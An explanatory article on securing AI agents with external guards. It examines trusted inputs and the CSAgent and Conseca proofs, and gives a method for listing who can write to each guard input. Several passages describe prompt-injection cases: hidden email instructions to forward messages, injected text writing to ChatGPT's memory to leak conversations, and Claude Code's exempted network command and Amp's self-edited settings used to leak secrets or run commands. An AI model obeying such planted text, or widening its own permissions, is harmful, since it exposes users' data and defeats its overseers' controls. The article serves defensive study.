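# Trusted Inputs in AI Agent Security: Auditing Context Vectors, System APIs, Sensors and User Data

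## What an agent's guard reads and what "trusted" means

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can send email, edit files, query a database or tap a phone screen on a user's behalf. Outsiders can trick the model, and it also makes mistakes on its own, so many developers place a second program, the guard, between the model and its tools. The guard checks each action the model proposes against a set of rules, called the policy, and either allows or blocks it.

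The comparison needs facts: who the user is, what they asked for, which file a path points to, what time it is. Other components supply those facts, and the guard usually accepts them without checking. If one of them is false, even a bug-free guard can allow a forbidden action or block a harmless one.

### From a request to a tool call

A cooking assistant serves as the running example for Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. The user writes "find me a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients". The agent searches a recipe database, asks the user to pick from the results, fetches the ingredient list, checks the pantry inventory and orders whatever is missing. Every step is a tool call or a message to the user, and every step returns an observation. Siu and colleagues write the choice of the action at step t as

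aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

where f is the language model, p is the user's request, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of earlier actions and observations, and Mₜ is the agent's stored memory. The user wrote p. The record is another matter, since it holds whatever the tools returned, including text from recipe blogs that anyone might have written. The model takes in all of it together when it picks the next action.

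Prompt injection exploits this mixing. An attacker plants text in data the agent will read, and the text makes the agent do something its user did not ask for. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* describes, for example, an email from an unknown sender that contains hidden instructions for the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The Forum, an industry body, calls this the indirect form, to distinguish it from the direct form, in which the user types the hostile text.

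Filtering for suspicious wording has limited use because the same words can be an attack or an ordinary instruction. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a particular file, which is legitimate when it comes from the user during a cleanup but destroys data when it comes from a stranger's document. Whether the instruction is an attack depends on who wrote it and what task is under way, and its wording doesn't include either fact.

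### Why the guard sits outside the model

Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, argues that training is not enough on its own. Attackers repeatedly got past model-based defenses in computer vision, and they keep getting past them in language models without much extra effort. The paper proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an ordinary process, as a program that might do anything and whose requests for files or network access must all pass through a check it does not control.

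Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a model acts as its own guard and correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If attempts were independent, a hundred of them would give roughly a 63% chance of at least one success, and a real attacker does better by searching for inputs that work. A deterministic guard always gives the same verdict on the same inputs, so an attacker can't get a refused request through by repeating it unchanged.

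The Frontier Model Forum doubts that deterministic controls alone can balance security and usefulness, and suggests adding classifiers that flag likely attacks. These lower the attacker's success rate but don't guarantee protection.

### One action through a guard

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a research framework built at Google that is simple enough to follow from end to end. Suppose Alice asks her agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any urgent ones.

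Before the agent acts, a language model called the policy generator writes rules for this one task. Conseca isolates the generator from the mail the agent will read. The generator receives Alice's request, the tool documentation, and context the developer has chosen to trust, which here consists of the usernames and email addresses on the system and the fact that the current user is Alice. For each tool, it returns whether the agent may use it, a condition on the arguments, and a reason in plain English. In the published example, the policy permits sending email if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at work.com, and the subject contains "urgent", and it forbids deleting any email.

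The agent then reads the inbox and proposes a call to the email tool, with a sender, a recipient and a subject. The guard looks up the policy's entry for that tool, finds that the policy allows such calls, and tests each argument against its pattern. If all match, the call runs. If one fails, the guard returns a denial with the reason, and the model can propose something else.

Context values enter this sequence early. The list of addresses shapes the policy, and after that the guard only compares strings. Other designs read values for each action. CSAgent checks its rules against a context vector, which is a list of current values such as a file path or the time. Both kinds of guard depend on values from elsewhere, so an error in the address list makes the whole policy wrong, and an error in the file path makes the decision on that action wrong.

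The policy is also an input and should be checked as carefully as the others. In the example above, the generator's stated reason limits recipients to users on the work email list, but its pattern accepts any address at work.com. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to confirm that each constraint matches its stated reason.

### Trusted, trustworthy and the trusted computing base

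In security engineering, "trusted" describes what can happen if a component fails, whereas in ordinary speech it is praise. The textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* uses the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Its example is an NSA employee seen in an airport toilet stall selling key material to a Chinese diplomat. Assuming nobody authorized the sale, he is trusted, because the agency's security depends on him, but he is not trustworthy.

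"Won't fail" is a demanding standard, so in practice a component counts as trustworthy when there is good reason to expect it not to fail. A designer who writes that a guard trusts the system clock means that the guard depends on the clock, which is not evidence that the clock is right.

The trusted computing base is everything the security argument depends on in this way. *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, in the glossary of the US standards institute NIST, defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a computer system that together enforce a security policy. This definition does not explicitly mention data. ATIS's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, from a telecommunications glossary, adds that enforcement depends on the mechanisms being correct and protected, and also on "the correct input of parameters related to the security policy".

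Designers try to keep the trusted base small, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves the agent's model and most tool outputs outside it. But if a guard consults a tool's output before deciding, its security depends on that output, even if the architecture diagram places it outside the base. Conseca keeps the agent's own model out of the base but includes another language model, the policy generator.

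### What the 1972 requirements cover

The guard's ancestor is the reference monitor. It appears in a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even though some of them might write hostile programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what that user may do. He set three requirements for it:

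- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the mechanism, its verdicts mean nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs escape the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied the test to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, including its supporting software, which was far too many to analyze.

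All three requirements concern the mechanism, so a monitor could meet them and still enforce the wrong permissions or accept an impostor as a legitimate user. In a passage headed "What The Principles Do Not Cover", Anderson wrote that the concept presupposes positive identification of all users at all times, physical security, and protected communication between users and the system. It also assumes working hardware. In his second volume, he added that the mechanism "is not a model of secure computing" and needs authorization, access control and correct labeling around it.

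Later standards treated the two matters separately. For class B3 systems, the Department of Defense criteria of 1985, known as the Orange Book, repeat Anderson's requirements. A separate requirement, label integrity, applies from the lower class B1 upward and says that the secrecy label on a file or user must accurately represent its level. When unlabeled data came in, the system had to get the level from an authorized user, so a person vouched for it before the monitor relied on it. An agent's guard relies on a recipient's address or a file path in the same way that the monitor relied on the label.

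ChatGPT's Memories feature shows what can go wrong when an agent trusts stored data that nobody has vouched for. The feature saves a user's preferences for later conversations, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as a presumably trusted source. In the macOS app, an injected instruction in an untrusted document or website could write to that store. The app then kept sending the user's later conversations to an attacker-controlled server. The attack broke the assumption that third-party text could not reach the memory.

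### The confused deputy

A monitor can also receive true values for everything it checks and still fail, because it never checks on whose behalf a program is acting. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it a license to write files in that directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found that the compiler had the license and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

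The check worked as designed. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license from the staff, with no way to specify which one applied to a given write. Anderson had identified part of this problem sixteen years earlier, when he wrote that in most systems a service routine could not determine who had called it and so could not validate the parameters it received.

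Tymshare first tried to fix the problem by adding a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorize the holder to write to it. A user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give.

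An email agent is in the same position as the compiler. It holds Alice's authority over her mailbox, and text from a stranger can influence how it uses that authority. A guard that checks only whether the agent may send mail for Alice will correctly find that it may, no matter who prompted the message. Siu and colleagues therefore treat the source of an instruction as a separate security property. They concede that a system has to infer which input led to an action, because this isn't explicit in the model's execution.

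### The form of the guarantee

Designers of guards offer guarantees of one general form: if the inputs are true and the guard runs correctly, no forbidden action runs. Let c be the actual state, c′ the values the guard receives, and P(a, c) the policy's decision on action a in state c. A correct guard runs a only when P(a, c′) is "allow", but the user needs P(a, c) to be "allow". The first condition implies the second if c and c′ agree on every value the policy uses. If they differ on any of those values, the guarantee is still true but does not apply.

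"Forbidden" here means forbidden by the policy, which may not match what the user would want. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once exempted a common network command from human approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an injected instruction used that exemption to leak secrets such as API keys. The approval check didn't stop the command because the policy allowed it.

For Conseca, Tsai and Bagdasarian trust the user's direct input, the context the developer has marked as trusted, the policy generator, the enforcement code, and the developer's integration of all this with the agent. They state that, given those assumptions, no external tool action runs outside the current task's policy.

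Timestamps count as trusted, while third-party emails do not. The prototype also treats email addresses and categories, the username, the tool documentation, and file and directory names as trusted. Some of these are less safe than timestamps. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an email address is long enough to carry hostile instructions, though a developer might reasonably accept addresses from a monitored domain. File names raise a similar worry, since a stranger can choose the name of a file that the user receives.

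Distrusting more inputs leaves the generator with less information for deciding which actions to permit. If Alice asks the agent to "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the generator cannot predict which actions those tasks will need because it cannot see the email. Marking the email as trusted would solve this, but anyone able to forge or alter it could then influence the policy.

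The early results are encouraging but limited. Tsai and Bagdasarian wrote 20 office tasks, of which the agent completed an average of 14.0 with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed none under a fixed policy that barred every change to files or mail. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that barred only deletion, but that policy did not stop inappropriate actions. To test security, the researchers added an email telling the reader to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities to another employee. With no policy, the agent followed this instruction even when its task was only to categorize mail. Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The planted message arrived by email, which Conseca already treats as untrusted, so the test checked enforcement but did not tamper with the trusted values.

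## Finding the trust assumption in a security argument

A guard's guarantee depends on its inputs being true, but papers seldom list that condition among a theorem's hypotheses. It may instead appear in the threat model, in the definition of "safe", or in a single adjective. An audit starts by finding this condition, because the auditor must know which values the argument depends on before checking who controls them.

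CSAgent is a good first exercise. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a guard for agents that operate a computer through programming interfaces (APIs), shell commands or the graphical screen. The paper gives a short proof and states its trust assumptions, so a reader can compare the two.

### How CSAgent decides

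Conseca generates a new policy for every request. With CSAgent, developers prepare policies for each app in advance, usually with a language model's help. Gong and colleagues chose fixed policies partly because policies generated for each request vary. When they had a model generate policies for the same functions several times, with its randomness set to zero, their average similarity was only about 0.76. Developers can also review a fixed policy and improve it over time.

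The drawback is that one function may need different rules for different purposes, so CSAgent files its policies by function and then by the user's intent. The published example for deleting a file has three intents:

- To clean up temporary files, the agent may delete a file only if it is in a designated temporary directory and is sufficiently old.
- To remove a specific file, the user must have mentioned that file explicitly, and it must not be critical to the system.
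- To organize files in bulk, the files must be verified duplicates or outdated versions, and a recent backup must exist.

The temporary-file policy is the simplest of these, with one rule about location and one about age. Each rule is a triple ⟨ctx_id, constraint, guidance⟩. The ctx_id identifies the value to check. The constraint compares that value with a constant or another value, for instance "age ≥ 30 days". The guidance is a hint for the user or the agent if the comparison fails.

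Each function also has a risk level. CSAgent always permits normal functions, such as reading the system time. Conditional ones, such as sending an email, must satisfy their rules. Dangerous ones, such as resetting the system, need special handling, for example the user's confirmation.

The current values sit in the context vector, CV = {ctx₁, ctx₂, …, ctxₙ}. Each entry holds an identifier, a value, and some metadata: the data type, the source, and how often the service refreshes it. A conditional function may run under intent i if

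∀ rule ∈ P(i): validate(rule.constraint, CV) = true

where P(i) is the policy for that intent. The source field has five possible settings. Gong and colleagues give the deletion rules in plain English without assigning sources to them, so the values on the right are only illustrations.

| Source | A value it could supply to the deletion guard |
|---|---|
| User request | The user wants temporary files cleaned up |
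| System API | When the file last changed |
| System command line | The directory in which the file is stored |
| Function parameters | The path that the agent has asked to delete |
| Agent history | The files that the agent has already deleted |

Suppose the user types "clear out my old temporary files". CSAgent passes the request to the agent and, at the same time, to a second language model called the intent extractor, which picks the matching intent from the app's list. The agent then proposes to delete a particular file. The CSAgent service looks up the cleanup policy, updates the vector and makes the two comparisons. If both succeed, the deletion goes ahead. If either fails, the service asks the user to decide or gives the agent the guidance so it can try something else.

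### The theorem and the definition inside it

Gong and colleagues introduce their Theorem 1 with the sentence "CSAgent ensures no unsafe operations are executed". In symbols:

∀t, f: Execute(f, t) ⇒ Safe(f, intent(uₜ), cvₜ)

Here f is a function, uₜ is the user's instruction at time t, and cvₜ is the context vector at that time.

The proof that only safe functions run is by contradiction. Suppose an unsafe function ran, which means it passed CSAgent's validation. If it was a normal function, it was safe by definition. If it was a dangerous function, the user authorized it, which is assumed to imply safety. If it was a conditional function, its rules held, so it was safe by Property 1. Each case contradicts the supposition that the function was unsafe.

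The argument is valid, and for conditional functions all of it rests on Property 1:

Safe(f, i, cvₜ) ⇔ ∀ rule ∈ P_f(i): validate(rule.constraint, cvₜ) = true

This defines a conditional function as safe when its rules hold for the context vector. Under this definition, the theorem means that if a conditional function ran, its rules held for the recorded values. The result usefully confirms that the design enforces its own rules, but it does not establish whether the deleted file really was old.

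A reader can find the trust assumption without following the proof by checking Safe's arguments. Gong and colleagues model the state of the system as a pair ⟨cvₜ, envₜ⟩, the context vector and the environment, where the environment includes system status, sensor data and external data. Safe depends on cvₜ but not on envₜ. Suppose two laptops have identical context vectors, but the file is a forgotten cache on one and this morning's work with the wrong date on the other. CSAgent deletes both files, and the theorem holds for both laptops.

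The second theorem, which concerns usefulness, has the same limit. It states that CSAgent can execute every safe operation. But if the recorded age of a harmless old file is too low, deleting it counts as unsafe, so the guard can block the deletion without contradicting the theorem.

The proof also assumes that nothing runs without passing validation, which is Anderson's "always invoked" requirement, and that every conditional function has a policy capturing all the necessary safety conditions. Gong and colleagues list the second assumption as Property 2 but later concede that fully correct and complete policies are unrealistic. Both assumptions belong in the auditor's notes. The assumption that the values are true is harder to notice because none of the listed properties contains it.

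### Writing down the missing premise

Software engineers have a vocabulary for this gap. Zave traces it to work with Michael Jackson that led to their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", which defines requirements, specifications and knowledge about the surroundings. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, explains the distinction with a car that releases its own handbrake. The requirement is that the handbrake shall be released if the motor's regime, or running speed, physically rises. The specification is that the variable handBrakeCtrl shall have the value "off" if the variable motor.Regime has the value "up". The software can meet the specification by itself, but it meets the requirement only if motor.Regime is "up" whenever the motor actually speeds up and the brake releases when handBrakeCtrl is "off".

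Theorem 1 is a result about the specification. To carry it over to the actual files, let cv*ₜ be the vector of true values at the moment when the service records cvₜ. The missing premise is

PolicySat(P_f(i), cvₜ) ⇒ PolicySat(P_f(i), cv*ₜ)

where PolicySat means that all the rules hold. In words, if the rules hold for the recorded values, they hold for the true ones.

This premise can hold even when the record is inaccurate. Suppose the age rule requires a file to be 30 days old before it can be deleted. If the service records 40 days for a file that is 35 days old, the record is wrong but the decision is right. If the file is actually two hours old, the premise fails and the guard permits a deletion that it should have blocked. Recording two hours for a file that is 40 days old blocks a harmless deletion but leaves the premise intact. An auditor concerned with safety can therefore concentrate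 on errors that turn a failed rule into a passed one, namely recorded ages that are too high and records that place files inside the temporary directories when they are outside them.

The handbrake also shows how a correct input can lead to a wrong action. Van Lamsweerde notes that a car's motor speeds up when the air conditioner starts. A controller that took every increase in motor speed as a sign of departure could therefore release the brake when the driver only wanted to cool the car. The sensor reading would be correct, but the designers would have misinterpreted it. A file's age is a similarly unreliable sign that nobody needs the file, since an old temporary file can be someone's only copy of a document. Correcting the inputs won't fix this, because the fault is in the policy.

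### Where the assumption appears in the paper

Gong and colleagues state the premise in prose, outside the proof. They assume in their threat model that the agent framework and the user's instructions are benign, and that the operating system and legitimate apps work as intended. They add that "context values extracted from these trusted components are also trusted". When they discuss prompt injection, they argue that an attacker may plant text on a web page, but the user's instruction and the context vector remain trustworthy because both come from "legitimate user inputs and authoritative system APIs".

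The sentence in the threat model extends trust from a component to every value it outputs. A component can work perfectly and still pass on something a stranger wrote, such as a file name. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), which presents a policy language and guard for agents, itself makes this distinction, noting that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text written by an attacker.

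The sentence about prompt injection lists two sources, user inputs and system APIs, but the definition of the context vector allows five. Even if command-line output counts as a system API, function parameters and agent history are missing. Comparing the two lists takes a minute, requires no mathematics, and shows which values the argument has not covered.

### The premise for each source

The function parameters come from the agent, and the threat model assumes that the agent's model may produce untrustworthy output. A compromised agent can therefore put any path into the call. For most parameters, this doesn't defeat the security argument, because the guard's whole purpose is to check parameters the agent chose. The path is part of the proposed action, and CSAgent captures it by intercepting the call. As long as the tool receives the same call that the guard checked, the recorded path is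 the true one. If the agent picks a path outside the temporary directories, the call fails the location rule, as it should.

The reply fails when a parameter serves as evidence of some other fact. If the deletion tool also accepted the file's age, or a flag showing that the user had agreed, the agent could enter whatever value would pass. Even the path has a little of this problem, since it is only a name and may lead to a file stored elsewhere. The location rule is about the file, so the guard should get the file's location from the operating system instead of inferring it from the text of the path. For each parameter, an auditor can check whether changing it would change what the tool does or only what the guard records.

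*Trident* (2026), a design with three language models, has rules that reflect this difference. Its guard reads the proposed call, the labels marking which arguments are trusted, some saved values, and a set of "declared external facts". If the output of one of the models, the Data-LLM, names a source for a value, that does not count as evidence of where the value came from. Before the check, the system replaces a shorthand for the user with that user's trusted identifier.

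Another possible reply comes from *Sapien* (2026), whose policy generator sees only the user's task and the tool documentation. Its guard may still read attacker-supplied data when it checks an action. The paper's defense is that this data is only an input to a fixed check, so the attacker cannot change the criteria. In CSAgent, this would mean that the cleanup policy always requires an old file in a temporary directory, whatever data an attacker plants. That limits the damage, since someone who could falsify only the recorded age could get recent temporary files deleted, but nothing from the user's documents folder. But it doesn't establish the premise, because a fixed rule will pass a two-hour-old file whenever the recorded age is 40 days.

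Whether a rule can rely on the agent's history depends largely on what the rule uses it for. CSAgent updates the history values after each action is complete, and its threat model treats the framework that updates them as trusted. A rule that limits the number of deletions can therefore rely on the history, because the framework can count calls. The bulk-organizing rule is less secure. It requires a recent backup, and a guard might take a completed backup command as proof that one exists, but the agent chose that command and could have backed up the wrong folder. Agenra, by Shivakumar and colleagues, treats attempts and results separately. A permitted call uses up part of the agent's quota even if the tool then fails, while only a successful call produces a result that later calls can use.

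Gong and colleagues treat the user's instruction uₜ as trustworthy, but the guard works with the intent and values, such as a recipient, that a language model extracts from it. They recognize that the extracted intent may differ from the true one, which they write as intent(uₜ) ≠ intent_true(uₜ), but they don't draw the same distinction between record and truth for the context vector. They respond that the extractor chooses from a limited list, that a similarity score filters out poor matches, and that a wrong choice typically makes validation fail and so does not lead to unsafe execution.

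Whether it does depends on the policies. Suppose the user asks to remove one named file and the extractor selects the cleanup intent instead. The guard then no longer requires that the user mentioned the file, so any temporary file that is old passes. To exclude this, the argument needs the stronger premise that if the recorded values satisfy the policy for the extracted intent, the true values satisfy the policy for the true intent. Wrongly extracted values can cause a similar failure. If the extractor returns a file name that the user never typed, its mistake satisfies the rule requiring an explicit mention.

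According to the implementation section, the extractor parses both the user's request and "environmental data (e.g., configurations)". If another person can edit a configuration file, their text reaches a language model whose output goes into the vector. The conclusion that prompt injection cannot influence validation would then depend on who can edit those files.

The premise is most plausible for system APIs and the system command line, because the operating system records where a file is and when it changed, and no other component is a better source for those facts. But calling a source "authoritative" is incomplete without saying what it is authoritative about. The operating system is authoritative about the modification time it has stored, but ordinary programs can often set that time, so it may differ from the file's real age. Other values are even further from what the operating system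 records. For example, CSAgent's example policy for a smart lock requires knowing whether the user is walking toward the door.

The prototype reads system values through command-line tools such as Android Debug Bridge, which lets a computer send commands to a phone. Gong and colleagues mention dedicated system services as another option, which would need the platform's vendor to take part. The phrase "authoritative system APIs" describes those services better than it describes the prototype's command-line tools.

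One could also defend CSAgent by arguing that every proof needs premises and that the paper declares its own. CSAgent is meant to contain an unreliable model on a trustworthy machine with an honest user. Under those conditions Theorem 1 is useful, because neither a hallucination nor a planted instruction can make a conditional action bypass the rules. Christodorescu and colleagues note that provable defenses generally rest on a stated security assumption. Cryptography assumes that a mathematical problem such as factoring is hard, and systems security can assume a trusted computing base that the attacker cannot tamper with. They find it unclear what the assumption could be for AI agents.

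One candidate for the trust assumption is that context values are true. Unlike the hardness of factoring, which is the same on every computer, the truth of a recorded file age depends on the machine, the app and the people who can write to both, so someone has to check the assumption again for each installation.

### What the evaluation tested

Gong and colleagues ran CSAgent on one benchmark for each way of operating a computer: AgentBench for shell commands, AgentDojo for APIs and AndroidWorld for phone screens. AgentDojo includes prompt injection attacks. Its attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's intended action, and its "utility under attack" measures how often the agent still completes the user's task.

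CSAgent lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 46.61% to 0%, but utility under attack fell from 54.26% to 41.61%. The table also includes a comparison guard that writes its policy before each action and a version of CSAgent with refined policies.

| Measure | No guard | Policy written before each action | CSAgent | CSAgent, refined policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 46.61% | 4.14% | 0% | 0% |
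| Attack success, AgentBench | not given | 1.00% | 0.11% | 0% |
| Attack success, AndroidWorld | not given | 5.09% | 1.21% | 0% |
| Utility under attack, AgentDojo | 54.26% | 33.03% | 41.61% | 54.23% |

By January 2026 the paper had a shorter title, *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, and its abstract reported that CSAgent stopped every attack in the benchmarks with a 5.42% loss of utility.

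A language model refined the policies using logs from both the utility tests and the security tests, over an average of 7.25 rounds per app. The resulting scores show that good policies exist for these tasks, but they are weaker evidence about tasks not used in the refinement.

Much of the lost utility comes from the choice of trusted sources. Gong and colleagues configured local sources, such as file systems and calendars, as trusted and online sources, such as the web and email, as untrusted. Many AgentDojo tasks need information from untrusted sources, and in those cases CSAgent blocks the action and asks for confirmation. On tasks in the Slack messaging app, utility under attack dropped from 64.76% to 18.10% before refinement. Gong and colleagues expect finer distinctions between sources to recover some of this utility. Trusting more sources would also help the agent finish its tasks,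 but the trust assumption would then have to hold for each added source. It is already questionable for calendars, since they can contain invitations from other people.

AgentBench and AndroidWorld had no suitable attacks, so Gong and colleagues wrote their own tests by pairing a user request with an action that violates it. For the temporary-file guard, this might be a request to clear the cache paired with a proposal to delete a signed contract. The guard should detect the mismatch, and it nearly always did. The few failures came from generated policies that weren't comprehensive enough.

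These pairs test whether the rules catch a wrong action. The added tests did not corrupt any context values, so they can't show what happens when the action looks right but the file's recorded age is false. The attack success rates are evidence for the policies and the enforcement code, but not for the missing premise that the context values are accurate.

### The same premise in other arguments

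*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) words the assumption differently. Its proof is by induction and starts from a state that human experts assert is safe. The system turns each proposed step into a logical formula and checks it against fixed safety rules, from which the paper concludes that every state the system can reach is safe. One of the proof's assumptions is "correct semantic abstraction", which means that the formula faithfully represents what the step would do. "Correct" has the same role here as "authoritative" in CSAgent. The paper concedes that translating open-ended language into formal terms is an unsolved research problem.

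*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) states more directly that its mechanism, TCT, "does not establish semantic truth". TCT controls which of an agent's changes to stored data become permanent, and its guarantees depend on capturing every piece of information that bears on the effect of an operation. They can therefore fail when a value is missing, a case that CSAgent's premise does not cover. For example, a deletion guard might have the right path and age for a file but no entry showing whether another program is using it.

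Some designs list their trusted and untrusted components. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for guards, lists user inputs, tool outputs, agent memory and conversation history as untrusted. CSAgent assumes that instructions are benign and accepts history as a source of context values, so the two designs make different assumptions about inputs that both would receive in practice. AARM also lists its own "context accumulator" as trusted. An auditor should ask what that trust covers, since a component can accurately store a conversation that contains false statements.

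Shivakumar and colleagues state their premises most fully. In their main example, an agent must send Alice the public fields of a private report once. The policy contains a placeholder for her address that only one field of one designated directory lookup can fill. Text from another tool cannot fill it, even if it is presented as a directory response. If a later lookup returns a different address, the placeholder becomes invalid for the rest of the task. They wrote the core of the guard in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs, and proved that any address in the placeholder came from the designated lookup.

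The address may still not be Alice's. The paper points out that a compromised directory can return the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its rule. The machine-checked proof doesn't rule this out, because Lean verifies the steps from premises to conclusion and has no access to the directory. The paper's labels have the same limit. The trust flag on a value records that someone declared its origin trusted, which does not prove the content correct.

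They also found a gap in their own policy. It required the message body to come from the tool that selects public fields, but did not restrict that tool's input, so an attacker's text could go through the tool and pass the check. An additional rule about the tool's input rejects such text.

Their paper has a table that lists the evidence for each main claim beside the assumptions that remain. The claim that public messages contain nothing derived from confidential sources still requires faithful labels, complete records of what each value depends on, and trustworthy tools for removing secrets. Their final result for the report task assumes "an authoritative designated directory". Gong and colleagues also use the word "authoritative", but here it is in the statement of the result and applies to a single named source. An auditor can go straight from that line to the directory and ask who can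 edit Alice's entry.

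## Listing the guard's inputs and who can write to each

A guard for an email agent may read a dozen values like Alice's directory entry, each with different people able to change it. An inventory puts them in one list. The policy is a better starting point than an architecture diagram, because a diagram shows the components the designers had in mind, while the rules name the values that can change a decision. The procedure has six steps:

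1. Go through the policy and the guard's code and write down every value they read. Include configuration files, saved answers and the policy itself.
2. Trace each value to its source, meaning the component that first recorded it. Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019), in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems*, a NIST guide, note that whatever hands over a value may be an intermediary that repackaged it.
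3. List everyone who can write to the value or influence it, at the source or on the way.
4. Name the channel, and any language model that transforms the value.
5. Record how old the value can be when the guard uses it.
6. Suppose the value is false, work through the rules again, and note which decisions change.

The third step takes the most work, because a list of user accounts won't show everyone who can influence the guard's inputs. *Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a guard for coding agents, describes a collaborator who adds a file to a shared code repository. The user's computer later downloads the change during routine work. The collaborator has no account on that computer but has chosen the name of a file on its disk.

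The table below applies the procedure to a hypothetical agent. The agent may reply to the sender of a message that Alice points out, write to colleagues in the company directory, and book meetings with them in free slots during working hours. Anything else needs her approval.

| Value | Source | Who can write or influence it | Channel | Model on the path | Age when used | What changes if it is false |
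|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's task | Her typed request | Alice; anyone at her unlocked device | Chat box | Intent extractor | Seconds to hours | Which rules apply |
| Sender of the message | Mail server's record | Mail administrators; possibly a sender who forges an address | Mail API | None | Fixed at delivery | Who may receive the reply |
| Colleagues' addresses | Company directory | Directory administrators; staff who edit their own entries | Directory lookup | None | Up to a day, if the app keeps a copy | Who may receive mail and invitations |
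| Free slots | Alice's calendar | Alice; her assistant; outsiders who send invitations; the agent | Calendar API | None | Minutes | Whether the agent may book a meeting |
| Current time | Server clock | Server administrators; the time service | Operating system | None | Under a second | Whether the working-hours rule passes |
| Recipient and text of a proposed email | The agent's call | The agent; everyone whose text it has read | Intercepted call | The agent's model | None, if the tool gets the same call | These values are the action itself |
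| Alice's approval | Her click | Alice; whoever can influence the description she sees | Confirmation window | The agent's model, if it writes the description | Seconds to hours | Whether an exceptional action runs |
| The rules | Policy file | Developers; anything with permission to edit the file | File read at startup | Policy generator, if there is one | Weeks | Every decision |

The most urgent rows are those where the agent can write a value that the guard uses to judge it. Hu and his coauthors state the general rule that whoever requests access must not be able to modify the attributes that decide the outcome. The calendar breaks this rule because the agent books meetings and the guard then reads the calendar. The policy file may break it too. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands that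 ran without approval. An injected instruction got the agent to extend the list, and the attacker could then run commands on the developer's machine. The design relied on the assumption that only the developer would write to the settings.

### What the established methods find and miss

Security engineers looked for dangerous inputs long before AI agents existed. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) reports that Microsoft has had documented methods since 1999, and describes a version for non-experts that begins with a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* lists four standard elements: processes, data stores, data flows, and interactors, which are the people and systems at the edges. For security work, the analyst adds trust boundaries, lines that mark where data passes between areas that deserve different levels of trust.

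In a diagram of Alice's agent, the guard is a process and the directory is a data store. A trust boundary separates both from the internet. Drawing the data-flow arrows tends to reveal writers that nobody had listed, such as the stranger whose invitation crosses the boundary into the calendar.

The analyst then checks each element against STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines them as follows:

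- Spoofing is making false identity claims.
- Tampering is unauthorized modification of data.
- Repudiation is denying an action one has performed.
- Information disclosure is leaking sensitive data to unauthorized parties.
- Denial of service is crashing or overloading a system.
- Elevation of privilege is manipulating a system to gain unauthorized privileges.

Only some categories apply to each element. For a data flow, Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) names tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. On the flow from the directory to the guard, someone could change an address in transit (tampering), learn whom Alice writes to (information disclosure), or make the lookup fail (denial of service). The inventory should also record whether the guard blocks the email or uses an old copy of the address when the lookup fails.

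The tampering category is much less useful when there is a language model on the path. Suppose the intent extractor reads Alice's request together with the email it refers to, and a stranger's wording in that email leads the extractor to return the wrong recipient. The stranger was allowed to send the email, the server delivered it unchanged, and the extractor's output reached the guard unchanged. The stranger chose the recipient even though nobody modified any data without authorization. An analyst could classify this as elevation of privilege at the extractor, but only if they already knew that text can redirect a model.

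One remedy is to count everyone who wrote any part of a model's input as a possible writer of its output. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes a guard called FORGE that does this. It keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, and links each message from a model to every message in the history that the model received. In the paper's main example, an agent tries to email an outside address, and the policy blocks the email because the links lead back to both a vendor's document and a confidential file. Extra links can cause unnecessary blocking, but a missing link hides part of the history from the policy.

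On a long task, this rule soon marks everyone as a possible writer of everything. *Trident* calls this label creep. An agent that replans after every observation would have to attach all earlier labels to each later action, and the task would stall.

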